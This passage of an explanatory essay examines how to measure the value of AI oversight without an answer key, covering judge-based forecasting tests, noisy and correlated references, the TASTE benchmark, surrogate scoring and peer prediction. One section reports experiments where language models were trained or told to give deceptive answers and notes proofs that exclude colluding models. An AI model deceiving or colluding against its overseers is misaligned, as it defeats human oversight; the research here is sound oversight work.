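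Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a prior, a probability distribution over how credible she would find the claim after ten more hours of research. Forecasters then predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research and explained their reasoning in comments. Finally, she drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours researching them.

Since the forecasters didn't know which claims she would draw, they had a reason to work on all ten. The same design could cover a hundred claims while she still researched only eight, although the organisers would have to raise the rewards in proportion.

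The main group was 19 people interested in forecasting. Their combined forecasts had an average log score of about −0.5, compared with about −4 for Van Nostrand's priors. On a yes-or-no question, using base-2 logarithms, a forecaster would get those scores by giving the correct answer a probability of 71% or 6%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the participants were forecasting whole distributions.

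To turn scores into a measure of value, the organisers treated the average of Van Nostrand's final distribution as the truth and calculated

value = (forecasters' score − prior's score) / (researcher's final score − prior's score),

giving more weight to claims that mattered more to the book's argument. This is the performance gap recovered from research on scalable oversight, with the three-minute prior as the weak score and the researched verdict as the ceiling. With round scores of −0.5 for the forecasters, −4 for the prior and 0 for the final verdict, the value is 3.5/4 = 87.5%. The forecasters would have supplied seven-eighths of what the research supplied.

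The forecasters also cost more. Counting the value of everyone's time, the organisers estimated that the 19 forecasters cost 120% as much per question as Van Nostrand did. Dividing 87.5% by 120% gives 73%, close to the published 72%, so a dollar spent on the forecasters bought about 72% as much as a dollar spent on Van Nostrand. The forecasters may still be worth the money, because they can work in parallel and her time is limited.

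A smaller group might have been more cost-effective, since most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each claim. If all 19 forecasters cost the same, two would cost about 13% as much as the research. But the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters, and later forecasters could see the running average and may have stayed close to it.

The organisers repeated the exercise with paid workers from an online platform, whose forecasts had a negative value. The formula gives a negative value whenever the forecasters score worse than the prior. If the workers had scored −4.4, for example, the value would be −0.4/4 = −10%, and accepting their forecasts would have been worse than keeping Van Nostrand's first impressions. On another measure, which used her whole final distribution rather than just its average, the workers did very slightly better than the prior. The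 organisers tentatively suggest that the workers were worse at guessing where she would end up but sometimes better at conveying how unsure she would be.

The workers were also at a disadvantage because they put in less effort and didn't know that Van Nostrand would be the judge. Whenever a person's verdict is the reference, knowing that person's habits improves measured accuracy.

### A weak prior and a judge who sets her own ceiling

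The 87.5% depends heavily on how bad the prior was. Someone who is confident and wrong scores −4, while someone who answers 50% on a yes-or-no question scores −1. The table changes only the baseline, keeping the forecasters at −0.5 and the ceiling at 0.

| Baseline's log score | Value of the forecasters | Value divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 87.5% | 73% |
| −2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| −1 | 50% | 42% |

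The organisers suspected that much of the forecasters' contribution was added uncertainty. If so, Van Nostrand could have gained much of the benefit without the forecasters by widening her own priors. Widened versions of her priors would have been a useful second baseline and required no new data.

The scoring also treated Van Nostrand's verdicts as correct, so it could not show that a forecaster was more accurate than she was. A forecaster who knew something about British law that she never found could lose points for a correct forecast. The organisers suggested that future forecasters give both a prediction of the judge's verdict and their own belief, as numbers. Someone who predicts the judge well and still disagrees with her may know something she has missed.

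The careful judge's final answer doesn't get the highest possible score, because the measure scores each distribution by the probability it puts at her average. A forecaster who put twice as much probability there as she did would outscore her by one point.

The most serious problem is that Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments before she decided. The organisers wanted her to benefit from the forecasters' work, and she thought it saved her up to an hour on some questions. To avoid influencing her too much, they removed all predictions and general opinions and left only sources and reasoning. On the legal climate claim, for instance, they cut a commenter's remark that it was probably true but kept the point that the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited the power of the king and gentry and strengthened merchants. After reaching her verdicts, she read the full comments, including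 what had been removed, and didn't change any verdict.

This safeguard hides the forecasters' conclusions but not their choice of evidence. The surviving remark about merchants still favours one side. If forecasters look up only the facts that support their view, and the judge relies on those facts, the forecasters have partly produced the verdict they are trying to predict. The organisers proposed running the same design on questions with known answers, without showing the judge any comments. An evaluator could also have a second judge research a few of the same items without seeing the comments.

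The organisers checked whether Van Nostrand agreed with herself. She spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and gave new verdicts. They found her highly consistent. This makes careless errors less likely, but she could have misread the same history in the same way both times.

Near-total agreement between the reference and the forecasters can still hide the cases that matter. The organisers' extreme example is an investor whose forecasters always predict that she won't invest. They are right 99 times out of 100 and wrong about the one company that makes all the money. A random sample of 50 such decisions would miss that company about 60% of the time.

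### What random errors in the reference do

A careful judge still makes mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the reference is wrong at a rate e, whoever happens to be right. An answer then counts as correct if it is right and so is the reference, or if both are wrong. If the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

When we subtract one such expression from another, the standalone e cancels, so the measured value of oversight is the true value multiplied by (1 − 2e). The results below are for an AI that is right 70% of the time alone and 80% with an overseer.

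| Error rate of the reference | AI alone | With overseer | Measured value | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 80% | +10 | 1× |
| 10% | 66% | 74% | +8 | 1.6× |
| 25% | 60% | 65% | +5 | 4× |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column shows roughly how many times as many items the evaluator needs to detect the difference equally clearly. This number grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², because the measured difference shrinks while the noise stays about the same. An evaluator who knows e can divide the measured value by (1 − 2e) to recover the true one, but this increases the standard error by the same factor.

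Two equally good judges who err independently can reveal e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree at a rate A,

1 − 2e = √(2A − 1).

In Baig and colleagues' experiment, pairs of researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons between research proposals before any discussion. Using one such researcher as the reference would shrink every true difference to about 24% of its size, so a 10-point gain would look like 2.4 points, and the evaluator would need about 17 times as many items to detect it. At 77% agreement, the rate on the pairs they kept, the same gain would look like 7.3 points. If the two judges share mistakes, they will agree more often and appear more reliable than they are. Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring rules make a related correction for a reference built from a crowd.

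When forecasts are probabilities, even independent errors in the reference can reverse the sign of the overseer's measured value. Suppose certain events happen 95% of the time, and the AI forecasts 95%. An overseer who lowers this to 80% makes the forecasts worse. But under a reference that is wrong 10% of the time, these events will appear to happen only 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 86% of the time. Since 86% is closer to 80% than to 95%, the overseer gets the better Brier loss. A noisy reference favours forecasts nearer to 50%, so it can make an overly cautious overseer look valuable when the AI's confidence was justified.

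### When the reference shares one side's mistakes

Correlated errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose an AI system and its overseer each give a yes-or-no verdict on 1,000 code changes and disagree on 100. The overseer is right on 60 of those and the AI on 40, so the overseer gets 20 more verdicts right, which raises accuracy by 2 percentage points.

The evaluator doesn't know this, and uses a more expensive AI judge built on the same model as the reference. The judge repeats the AI's mistake on 30 of the 60 changes where the overseer was right, and is wrong on 2 of the 40 where the AI was right. By its count the overseer won 32 of the disputes and the AI 68, so the measured value of oversight is −3.6 points, even though the overseer actually improved the results.

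If this judge is right on all the other 900 changes, it is right on 96.8% overall. The evaluator can therefore learn almost nothing from that figure about whether the judge can settle disputes between this AI and this overseer. The measured value of oversight changes sign if the judge repeats more than 12 of the AI's 60 mistakes.

The reference's errors on the 900 undisputed changes don't affect the difference between the two sides' scores, because both sides gain or lose the same points there. An evaluator can therefore save money by sending the expert only the disputed changes.

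A human reference can err in the overseer's favour instead. If the senior engineer trained the reviewers, they may all distrust an unusual but sound way of writing code. The engineer will then approve corrections that make the code worse. Ideally the reference would have nothing in common with either side, for instance an outside engineer who can run the code as well as read it.

### Researchers' preferences as the answer key

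Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark from such judgments. It tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. The label for each of the 92 pairs comes from a single researcher.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels, while the worst model matched about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so Fable 5 is only just above chance, and chance could explain every other model's score.

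The human score for comparison is 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues picked a score for each proposal at random from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person behind the label, and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Readers also questioned whether the comparison was fair, because the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores, while the models had not. A member of the team behind Baig and colleagues' benchmark replied with a narrower conclusion, that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had written little reasoning and had no web search. More reasoning did seem to help Fable 5, which scored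 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest.

### What near-chance agreement can show

A low score on TASTE shows that a model can't yet reliably predict what these researchers would say. It is harder to establish whether the model is bad at recognising good research, because the labels may be wrong.

On two-choice questions, a model's true accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with the labels by at most the labels' error rate, because each wrong label changes the score on only one item. If two equally good and independent researchers agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, so their labels have an error rate of about 13%. If a model matches 60% of those labels, its true accuracy is between 47% and 73%. If the labels are only 70% right because the researchers share some mistaken beliefs, the range is 30% to 90%. Near-chance agreement is therefore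 good evidence of poor judgment only for someone who already trusts the labels.

An average near 50% can also hide a systematic difference. Fable 5 matched the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, or about 55. For the 74 pairs that compared proposals written for different research questions, it matched 69%, or about 51. It therefore matched only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, far fewer than the 9 expected from guessing, although 18 pairs is a tiny sample.

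The likely reason is that the models applied a different standard, which is much easier to fix than an inability to judge research. The scoring guide asked researchers not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The models saw the same guide, but Baig and colleagues found that this consideration drove 42% of the models' explanations on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on the others. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

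*SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research ideas from unsound ones, contains a similar case. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts rated low in soundness. With a more aggressive prompt it caught 55.6%, but the share of sound proposals it recognised fell from 100% to 74.4%. *SoundnessBench* also scores the same predictions on the same proposals against two references, labels derived from conference reviews and experts' own reading of the proposals. Evaluators of oversight could do the same. If the overseer helps according to one reference and does harm according to the other, the result mainly reflects the choice of reference.

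Higher agreement doesn't always mean better judgment either. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' past preferences, the models often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. These shortcuts can raise the agreement score without improving the choice of research.

Scoring against results avoids some of these problems. Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have measured research taste by citations, publication or experimental results. Of these, only experimental results don't depend on other researchers' opinions. But an experiment can be run only if somebody has the resources to carry out the proposal, and it takes far longer than asking for an opinion.

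### Questions with several defensible answers

More careful experts would still disagree about some proposals. About 32% of the disagreements in Baig and colleagues' discussions were misunderstandings or gaps in knowledge, and 23% were about facts. More time or later experiments could settle those. But in 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. Neither researcher is necessarily wrong in these cases, so scoring an overseer against one of them treats a difference in priorities as a mistake.

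Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied cases where a single rater would accept more than one answer, which they call rating indeterminacy. For example, a rater asked whether a comment is toxic may think that it depends on the context, or on what the instructions mean by "toxic". Evaluators usually force raters to pick one answer anyway, then combine the picks into a single label that they treat as correct. The evaluators then choose the AI judge that matches those labels most often.

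An invented example shows how this can select the wrong judge. Of 100 comments, 70 are clear and 30 could reasonably go either way. Human raters who must pick one label call all 30 borderline comments acceptable. Judge A gets the 70 clear comments right but calls the borderline ones toxic, so it agrees with the humans 70% of the time. Judge B gets 15 clear comments wrong but labels the borderline ones as the humans do, so it agrees 85% of the time. Judge B looks better, even though it made 15 mistakes and Judge A made none.

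Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters and AI judges to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Judge A could then mark both answers for the 30 borderline comments and match the humans on all 100. Whoever uses the judge can decide afterwards what to do with the borderline comments. A children's website might remove them all, and a forum for political debate might keep them.

Across 11 rating tasks and 8 commercial models, judges chosen by the usual method sometimes performed as much as 30% worse than those chosen with the multiple-answer ratings. On a toxicity task, the usual method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh of eight, but Mistral Small came first when raters could mark both answers.

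Collecting more forced choices doesn't solve the problem. If half of the raters say "toxic" and half say "not toxic", they may hold firm and opposite views, or they may all think that either answer is fine and pick at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people rate, forced choices don't determine which answers raters would have accepted unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

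A forced-choice reference, which allows only one correct answer per case, can change the sign of the value of oversight. Suppose an overseer changes 10 of an AI's 100 verdicts. Two changes correct clear errors, and the other eight replace one defensible answer with another. If the reference happens to match the AI's answers on those eight, the overseer's value is 2 − 8 = −6 points. If it matches the overseer's, the value is +10. A reference that counts both answers as correct gives +2, which is the overseer's actual contribution to accuracy.

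### How far an AI judge can stretch expert labels

Expert time limits the size of the sample, so one option is to have an AI judge label thousands more items and use the expert only to correct the judge's bias. For example, an AI judge might mark 74% of a system's 10,000 answers correct. On a random 200 of those answers, the judge marks 76% correct and the expert marks 81% correct. The judge is 5 points too harsh on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 79%.

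This correction removes the AI judge's average bias however bad the judge is, but the expert's labels still limit the result's precision. In the best case, with unlimited AI verdicts and the most efficient weighting, the share of expert labels saved equals the squared correlation between the AI's verdicts and the expert's.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

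Suppose the judge and the model each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and never the same ones. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees, which happens on 20% of the questions. Half of those marks are mistakes, so a mark alone doesn't show which of the two was wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the model's actual errors is 0.44, so an evaluator who would need 100 expert labels without the judge still needs 56 with it.

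| Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy | How their errors relate | Expert labels needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Never on the same question | 56 |
| 80% | 80% | Independent | 74 |
| 95% | 80% | Independent | 27 |

A judge that is clearly better than the model saves a lot of expert work, as the last row shows. But an evaluator testing oversight of the most capable available system has no better AI to use as the judge, and will have to pay for most of the expert labels.

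### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert knows the answer, but several can each rule out some possibilities. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's problem isn't cardiac without knowing what it is. *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (ICLR 2026) shows that such partial knowledge is enough for an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, exactly one of them correct. The evaluator picks one of the K at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is right. If the specialist says no, the evaluator has ruled out one of the K − 1 wrong answers, each with the same probability. An AI system that answered correctly can't have given the excluded answer. One that answered wrongly will have given it with probability 1/(K − 1). If the AI's accuracy is a, the share of questions on which the specialist excludes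 its answer is therefore

r = (1 − a)/(K − 1), so a = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With five possible answers and 250 questions, specialists will say yes to about 50 and no to about 200. If the AI gave the excluded answer on 12 of the 200, then r is 6% and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.06 = 76%. The 50 questions with a yes are also useful, because their correct answers are known.

Excluding one answer is much less informative than knowing the right one. The estimate of 76% has a standard error of 6.7 points, compared with 3.0 points for 200 complete answers. The evaluator needs

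(K − 2 + a)/a

times as many exclusions as complete answers for the same precision, which is about five times as many here. With two possible answers the ratio is 1, since ruling out one answer establishes the other.

The evaluator can then estimate the value of oversight by subtraction. If the specialists exclude the AI's own answer on 12 of the 200 questions and the answer given with the overseer on 7, the estimated gain is 4 × (12 − 7)/200, or 10 percentage points. The precision of this estimate depends on how many questions are in both groups. If 5 are, the standard error is about 6 points, so the evaluator would need several hundred more questions to be confident that the overseer helps.

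The evaluator must choose at random which answer to ask about. If specialists choose for themselves, they will tend to exclude the most obviously wrong answer, which a capable AI rarely gives. The AI might then never give an excluded answer, and the formula would put its accuracy at 100% however many subtler mistakes it made. Specialists must also be right when they exclude an answer. If they wrongly exclude the correct answer on 2% of the 200 questions, and the AI gave that answer each time, the accuracy estimate falls by 4 × 2 = 8 percentage points. Specialists should therefore be able to say when they aren't sure, and the evaluator should then ask someone else.

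## Using agreement among forecasters or models as the reference

An evaluator who can't afford even a sample of careful verdicts, or can't find anyone able to give them, can use the other participants' answers as a substitute for the ground truth. Unlike Metaculus' Peer scores, which also compare forecasters with each other but only once the outcome is known, the methods below never use the outcome.

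Methods that use agreement as the reference treat a match between independent judgments as evidence that they are correct. If two reviewers who have never spoken both report a bug on line 40, the most likely explanation is that line 40 has a bug. The inference fails if both learned the same wrong rule from the same textbook, and most problems with these methods come from the possibility of shared errors like this.

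### Scoring against the crowd

Proxy scoring replaces the outcome with an estimate of the event's probability, which the evaluator takes from other people's forecasts. If the AI system says p, the overseer changes this to q and the estimate is y, the measured gain in Brier loss is

(p − q)(p + q − 2y).

This is the formula for the true gain, with y in place of the true probability t. Because the formula is linear in y, y can be wrong on individual items as long as its errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the overseer's corrections.

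A plain average of forecasts tends to sit too close to 50%, partly because each person has only some of the evidence. Jens Witkowski and colleagues, who proposed proxy scoring in 2017, therefore recommended pushing the average towards 0 or 1. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give the formula as

y = x² / [x² + (1 − x)²],

where x is the average forecast. An average of 0.80 becomes 0.94, and 0.45 becomes 0.40. Take the earlier example of a system that says 0.7 and an overseer who lowers it to 0.5. If the crowd's average is 0.45, the measured gain is +0.08. If the average is 0.60, y is 0.69 and the gain is −0.04. The evaluator should leave the system and the overseer out of the crowd, since each would pull the estimate towards its own forecast.

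### Predicting what another skilled group will say

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters are scored on how well they predict the forecast of another skilled group working separately on the same question. If the groups can't communicate, the best guess at the other's forecast is usually whatever the evidence supports.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). On questions that later resolved, people scored reciprocally were about as accurate as people scored on accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different Covid-19 policies would affect deaths, where most of the relevant outcomes can never be observed.

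Scoring people on how well they predict another group's forecasts gives them little reason to report what only they know. An overseer who believes there is a 60% chance of a flaw, but expects the other group to say 20%, gets the best score by reporting 20%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, avoided losing this information by asking participants for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of other people's.

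The tournament also shows that the measured value of oversight can depend heavily on which group serves as the reference. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. If an AI system forecasts 3% and an overseer lowers this to 1%, the change counts as an improvement when the superforecasters are the reference but makes the forecast worse when the experts are.

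In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts also tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This may be because the better forecasters worried less, or because people with unusual views find others harder to predict. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

The two groups could also both be wrong. On average, the superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A forecaster who had said 50% would have scored poorly against either group's average, despite being closer to the outcome.

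### Correcting for a reference that makes mistakes

Proxy scoring needs an estimate with no systematic error, but surrogate scoring can use a reference that errs systematically if the evaluator knows its error rates. Let z be a yes-or-no substitute for the outcome, such as another reviewer's verdict. Its false-alarm rate e₀ is the chance that z = 1 when the truth is 0, and its miss rate e₁ is the chance that z = 0 when the truth is 1.

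Let L₁ be the loss that a forecast deserves if the event happened, and L₀ the loss it deserves if it didn't. The evaluator sees only z, so the aim is to find a loss R₁ to charge when z = 1 and a loss R₀ to charge when z = 0 that come out right on average in both cases:

(1 − e₁)R₁ + e₁R₀ = L₁ (the event happened)

e₀R₁ + (1 − e₀)R₀ = L₀ (it didn't).

Solving these two equations gives

R₁ = [(1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

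R₀ = [(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

A forecast of 0.8 has a Brier loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. With both error rates at 0.2, the corrected losses are

R₁ = (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.16

R₀ = (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.84.

A real Brier loss is never negative. Here the negative value offsets the loss of 0.84 that a good forecast receives when the event happens but z misses it. If the event happened, the average loss is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, as it should be. If it didn't, the average loss is 0.64.

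The correction also fixes the error in an example from the previous section, where an overseer who lowered a justified forecast of 95% to 80% scored better than the AI against a reference that was wrong 10% of the time. After correction, the AI's expected loss is 0.0475 and the overseer's is 0.07, the same values that real outcomes would give.

Like the simpler correction for accuracy in the previous section, this correction adds noise. With both error rates at 20%, the evaluator needs up to about three times as many items as with real outcomes. If the two rates add up to 1, the formula fails, because z is then as likely to be 1 when the true outcome is 0 as when it is 1.

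### Estimating the error rates from agreement

The evaluator still has to find e₀ and e₁ without an answer key. Liu and colleagues do it by counting how often participants agree. For each item, they pick three participants at random and turn each one's probability into a verdict by a weighted coin flip, so that a forecast of 0.7 becomes a "yes" 70% of the time. If π is the share of items on which the truth is "yes", then

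share of items with a "yes" from the first participant = π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀

share with a "yes" from the first two = π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²

share with a "yes" from all three = π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

That makes three equations with three unknowns. Suppose reviewers are looking for bugs in code changes, and the three shares are 38%, 22% and 15.9%. These shares fit equally well if 30% of the changes have bugs and each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, or if 70% have bugs and each reviewer is wrong 80% of the time. No amount of data on agreement can distinguish between these solutions, so the evaluator has to know from another source whether more than half of the changes have bugs.

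Liu and colleagues make three other main assumptions. The items must be independent and similar enough that the error rates are the same for every item, which fails if reviewers are good at one programming language and bad at another. Each participant must follow the same reporting strategy on every item. Finally, given the truth of an item, one participant's report must not help predict another's. The method also needs many items and participants for its estimates to become stable.

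The independence assumption is the hardest to satisfy with AI systems. If the three reviewers are copies of one model that always give the same verdict and flag 38% of the changes, all three shares are 38% and the equations return error rates of zero, however often the model is wrong. If the reviewers instead give the same verdict on a random half of the changes and judge the rest independently, the equations return an error rate of about 9% when the true rate is 20%.

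### How closely surrogate scores follow real ones

In an earlier version of *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts with known outcomes. Seven came from geopolitical forecasting competitions, and seven from experiments with questions on topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. They calculated each person's score from the other participants' forecasts alone, then compared it with the person's real Brier score.

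The correlation was above 0.8 on nine of the 14 datasets. Proxy scoring reached that level on at most six, and three other methods that score people by how well their reports correlate with other people's reached it on two or fewer. The surrogate scores somewhat understated differences. When two groups of forecasters' real scores differed by 0.10, their surrogate scores differed by about 0.08 on average.

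These results are impressive for a method that never uses an outcome. But the majority was right 86% to 96% of the time on the competition questions, and agreement is a good guide when the crowd is that accurate. In the other experiments, the majority was right only 58% to 76% of the time.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used such scores on the same kind of data to pick the best-scoring people and average only their forecasts. With surrogate scores, this lowered the Brier loss from 0.145 for the whole crowd to about 0.11, averaged over the 14 datasets. But on one set of 90 questions answered by 20 people, where the majority was right 62% of the time, it raised the loss from 0.24 to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question.

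Surrogate scores have also been used to award real prizes. SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, aimed to estimate how likely thousands of published social science findings were to hold up if someone repeated the study. Researchers would repeat only about 250 of the studies, and the results would take a year or more. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes monthly prizes for the forecasters with the best surrogate scores. The prizes seemed to increase participation. Forecasts weighted by these scores correlated strongly with prices in a betting market on the same findings. That is mildly reassuring, but survey respondents and traders can share misconceptions about which studies are sound, and Liu, Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confirm they had found the best experts.

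### Who can predict whom

In a different approach, participants predict each other. Qiu, Carroll and Allen introduce it with a puzzle in their ICLR 2026 slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. If a circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 until it returns to its starting point, how many times does it rotate? The answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds a rotation. Most people say three, the ratio of the radii, and the people who set the question for an American university entrance exam in 1982 also got it wrong.

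The evaluator also asks everyone to predict the most common answer. Someone who knows that the answer is four can probably guess that most people will say three. Someone who believes it is three will also predict three, and won't expect anyone to say four. If Alice correctly predicts Bob's answer and Bob fails to predict Alice's, Alice is the stronger expert under the proposed rule. The evaluator can apply this rule without being able to do the mathematics.

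This rule is attractive for oversight because a lone dissenter can win. An overseer who says the AI will wrongly approve a change does well if the AI does approve it and had expected the overseer to agree. However, the rule assumes that both parties are honest, start from the same background beliefs and reason perfectly from their evidence. A reviewer who has watched the same AI system for a year may predict it well from familiarity alone. An AI system that has read a great deal of human writing may also be good at predicting people, including on questions where the people are right.

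Rewarding people under this rule creates another problem, because a participant can predict the other honestly but answer the question at random, which makes their own answer impossible to predict. To avoid this, the slides propose that participants only answer the question, while a third party uses one participant's answer to predict the other's. This is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that economists developed to reward honest answers when nobody can verify them.

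### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested this version on AI models. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third model, which I will call the predictor here because it may be far from expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after reading the source's. The source's score is

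ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is ln 2.5 = +0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it to 0.1, the score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. Each model takes turns as source and target, and its score is its average as a source. The answers in these experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning, so the predictor was mostly predicting the reasoning.

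Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models share the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, so no model gains by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, roughly the same result holds for a large pool of participants and predictors whose beliefs are drawn from the same population. Neither proof covers models that collude.

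In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) to give deceptive answers. Then training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on an AI judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

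In another experiment, they told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked how well the scores distinguished the two groups. An AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the predictor.

Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising result by comparing the predictor to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from a witness, but one who can't has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a lying one does a lot of damage. The gap between the honest and lying witnesses' scores is therefore wider with the less capable juror, which makes the liar easier to spot.

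An honest overseer can still be wrong, so an evaluator needs more than a way to detect deception. The researchers also measured how closely the scores tracked whether answers were correct, using participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Correlation with correctness: peer prediction | Correlation with correctness: AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
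| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong label are usually low, so the pattern matters more than the absolute numbers. Peer prediction favoured wrong answers when the predictor had 7 billion parameters. An evaluator therefore has to choose the predictor carefully, and Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of questions with known answers.

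That advice works only if the small set resembles the real task, and the results varied greatly by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Work without an answer key, such as judging research proposals, may be more like the humanities than mathematics, so a predictor chosen on mathematics problems could be badly misleading there.

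### Probabilities that contradict each other

Consistency checks test whether one forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so they need no other participants. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, and a program can't be more likely to crash within a month than within a year.

Suppose an AI system gives a program a 30% chance of crashing within a month and 20% within a year. At least one of these must be wrong. An overseer who changes both to 25% improves the total Brier loss whatever happens:

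| What happens | AI's total loss | Overseer's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Crash within a month | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| First crash later in the year | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| No crash | 0.130 | 0.125 |

This is a rare case in which the evaluator can tell whether oversight helped or hurt without knowing anything about the truth. The guarantee holds because the overseer moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent pair. If the overseer instead raises the second forecast to 30%, the pair is also consistent, but its loss if there is no crash is 0.18, which is worse than the AI's.

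The guaranteed gain is small, only 0.005 here, and it is zero when an AI system's forecasts are already consistent. A forecaster can also be consistent and completely wrong, for instance by giving a program that crashes every day a 1% chance of crashing within a month and 2% within a year. Still, Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. That relationship could weaken if developers trained models to pass the checks, since a model can become more consistent without learning anything about the world.

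### When the overseer alone is right

Oversight is most valuable when the overseer catches something that the AI and everyone else missed. In every such case, scoring against agreement treats the overseer's correction as a mistake. If five AI systems each give a code change a 10% chance of containing a flaw, proxy scoring uses about 1% as the reference. If the change does contain a flaw and the overseer puts the chance at 90%, the overseer appears to worsen the Brier loss by 0.78 but actually improves it by 0.80.

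Defenders of these methods can reply that single items don't matter, because the overseer will come out ahead over many of them. That depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions and an overseer corrects every error, so the true value of oversight is +20 points. The reference is a second model that is also wrong 20% of the time, and c is the chance that it repeats any given mistake of the first.

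The overseer agrees with the second model whenever that model is right, or 80% of the time. The AI agrees with it when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 60% + 40% × c of the time. The measured value of oversight is the difference:

| Chance that the second model repeats a mistake (c) | Measured value of oversight |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | +12 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −4 points |
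| 80% | −12 points |
| 100% | −20 points |

If the models' errors are independent, the reply is correct, and dividing the 12 points by 0.6, as in surrogate scoring, recovers the 20. But if the second model repeats more than half of the first model's mistakes, a perfect overseer looks harmful. This threshold is one half whatever error rate the two models share. Adding more questions won't help, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

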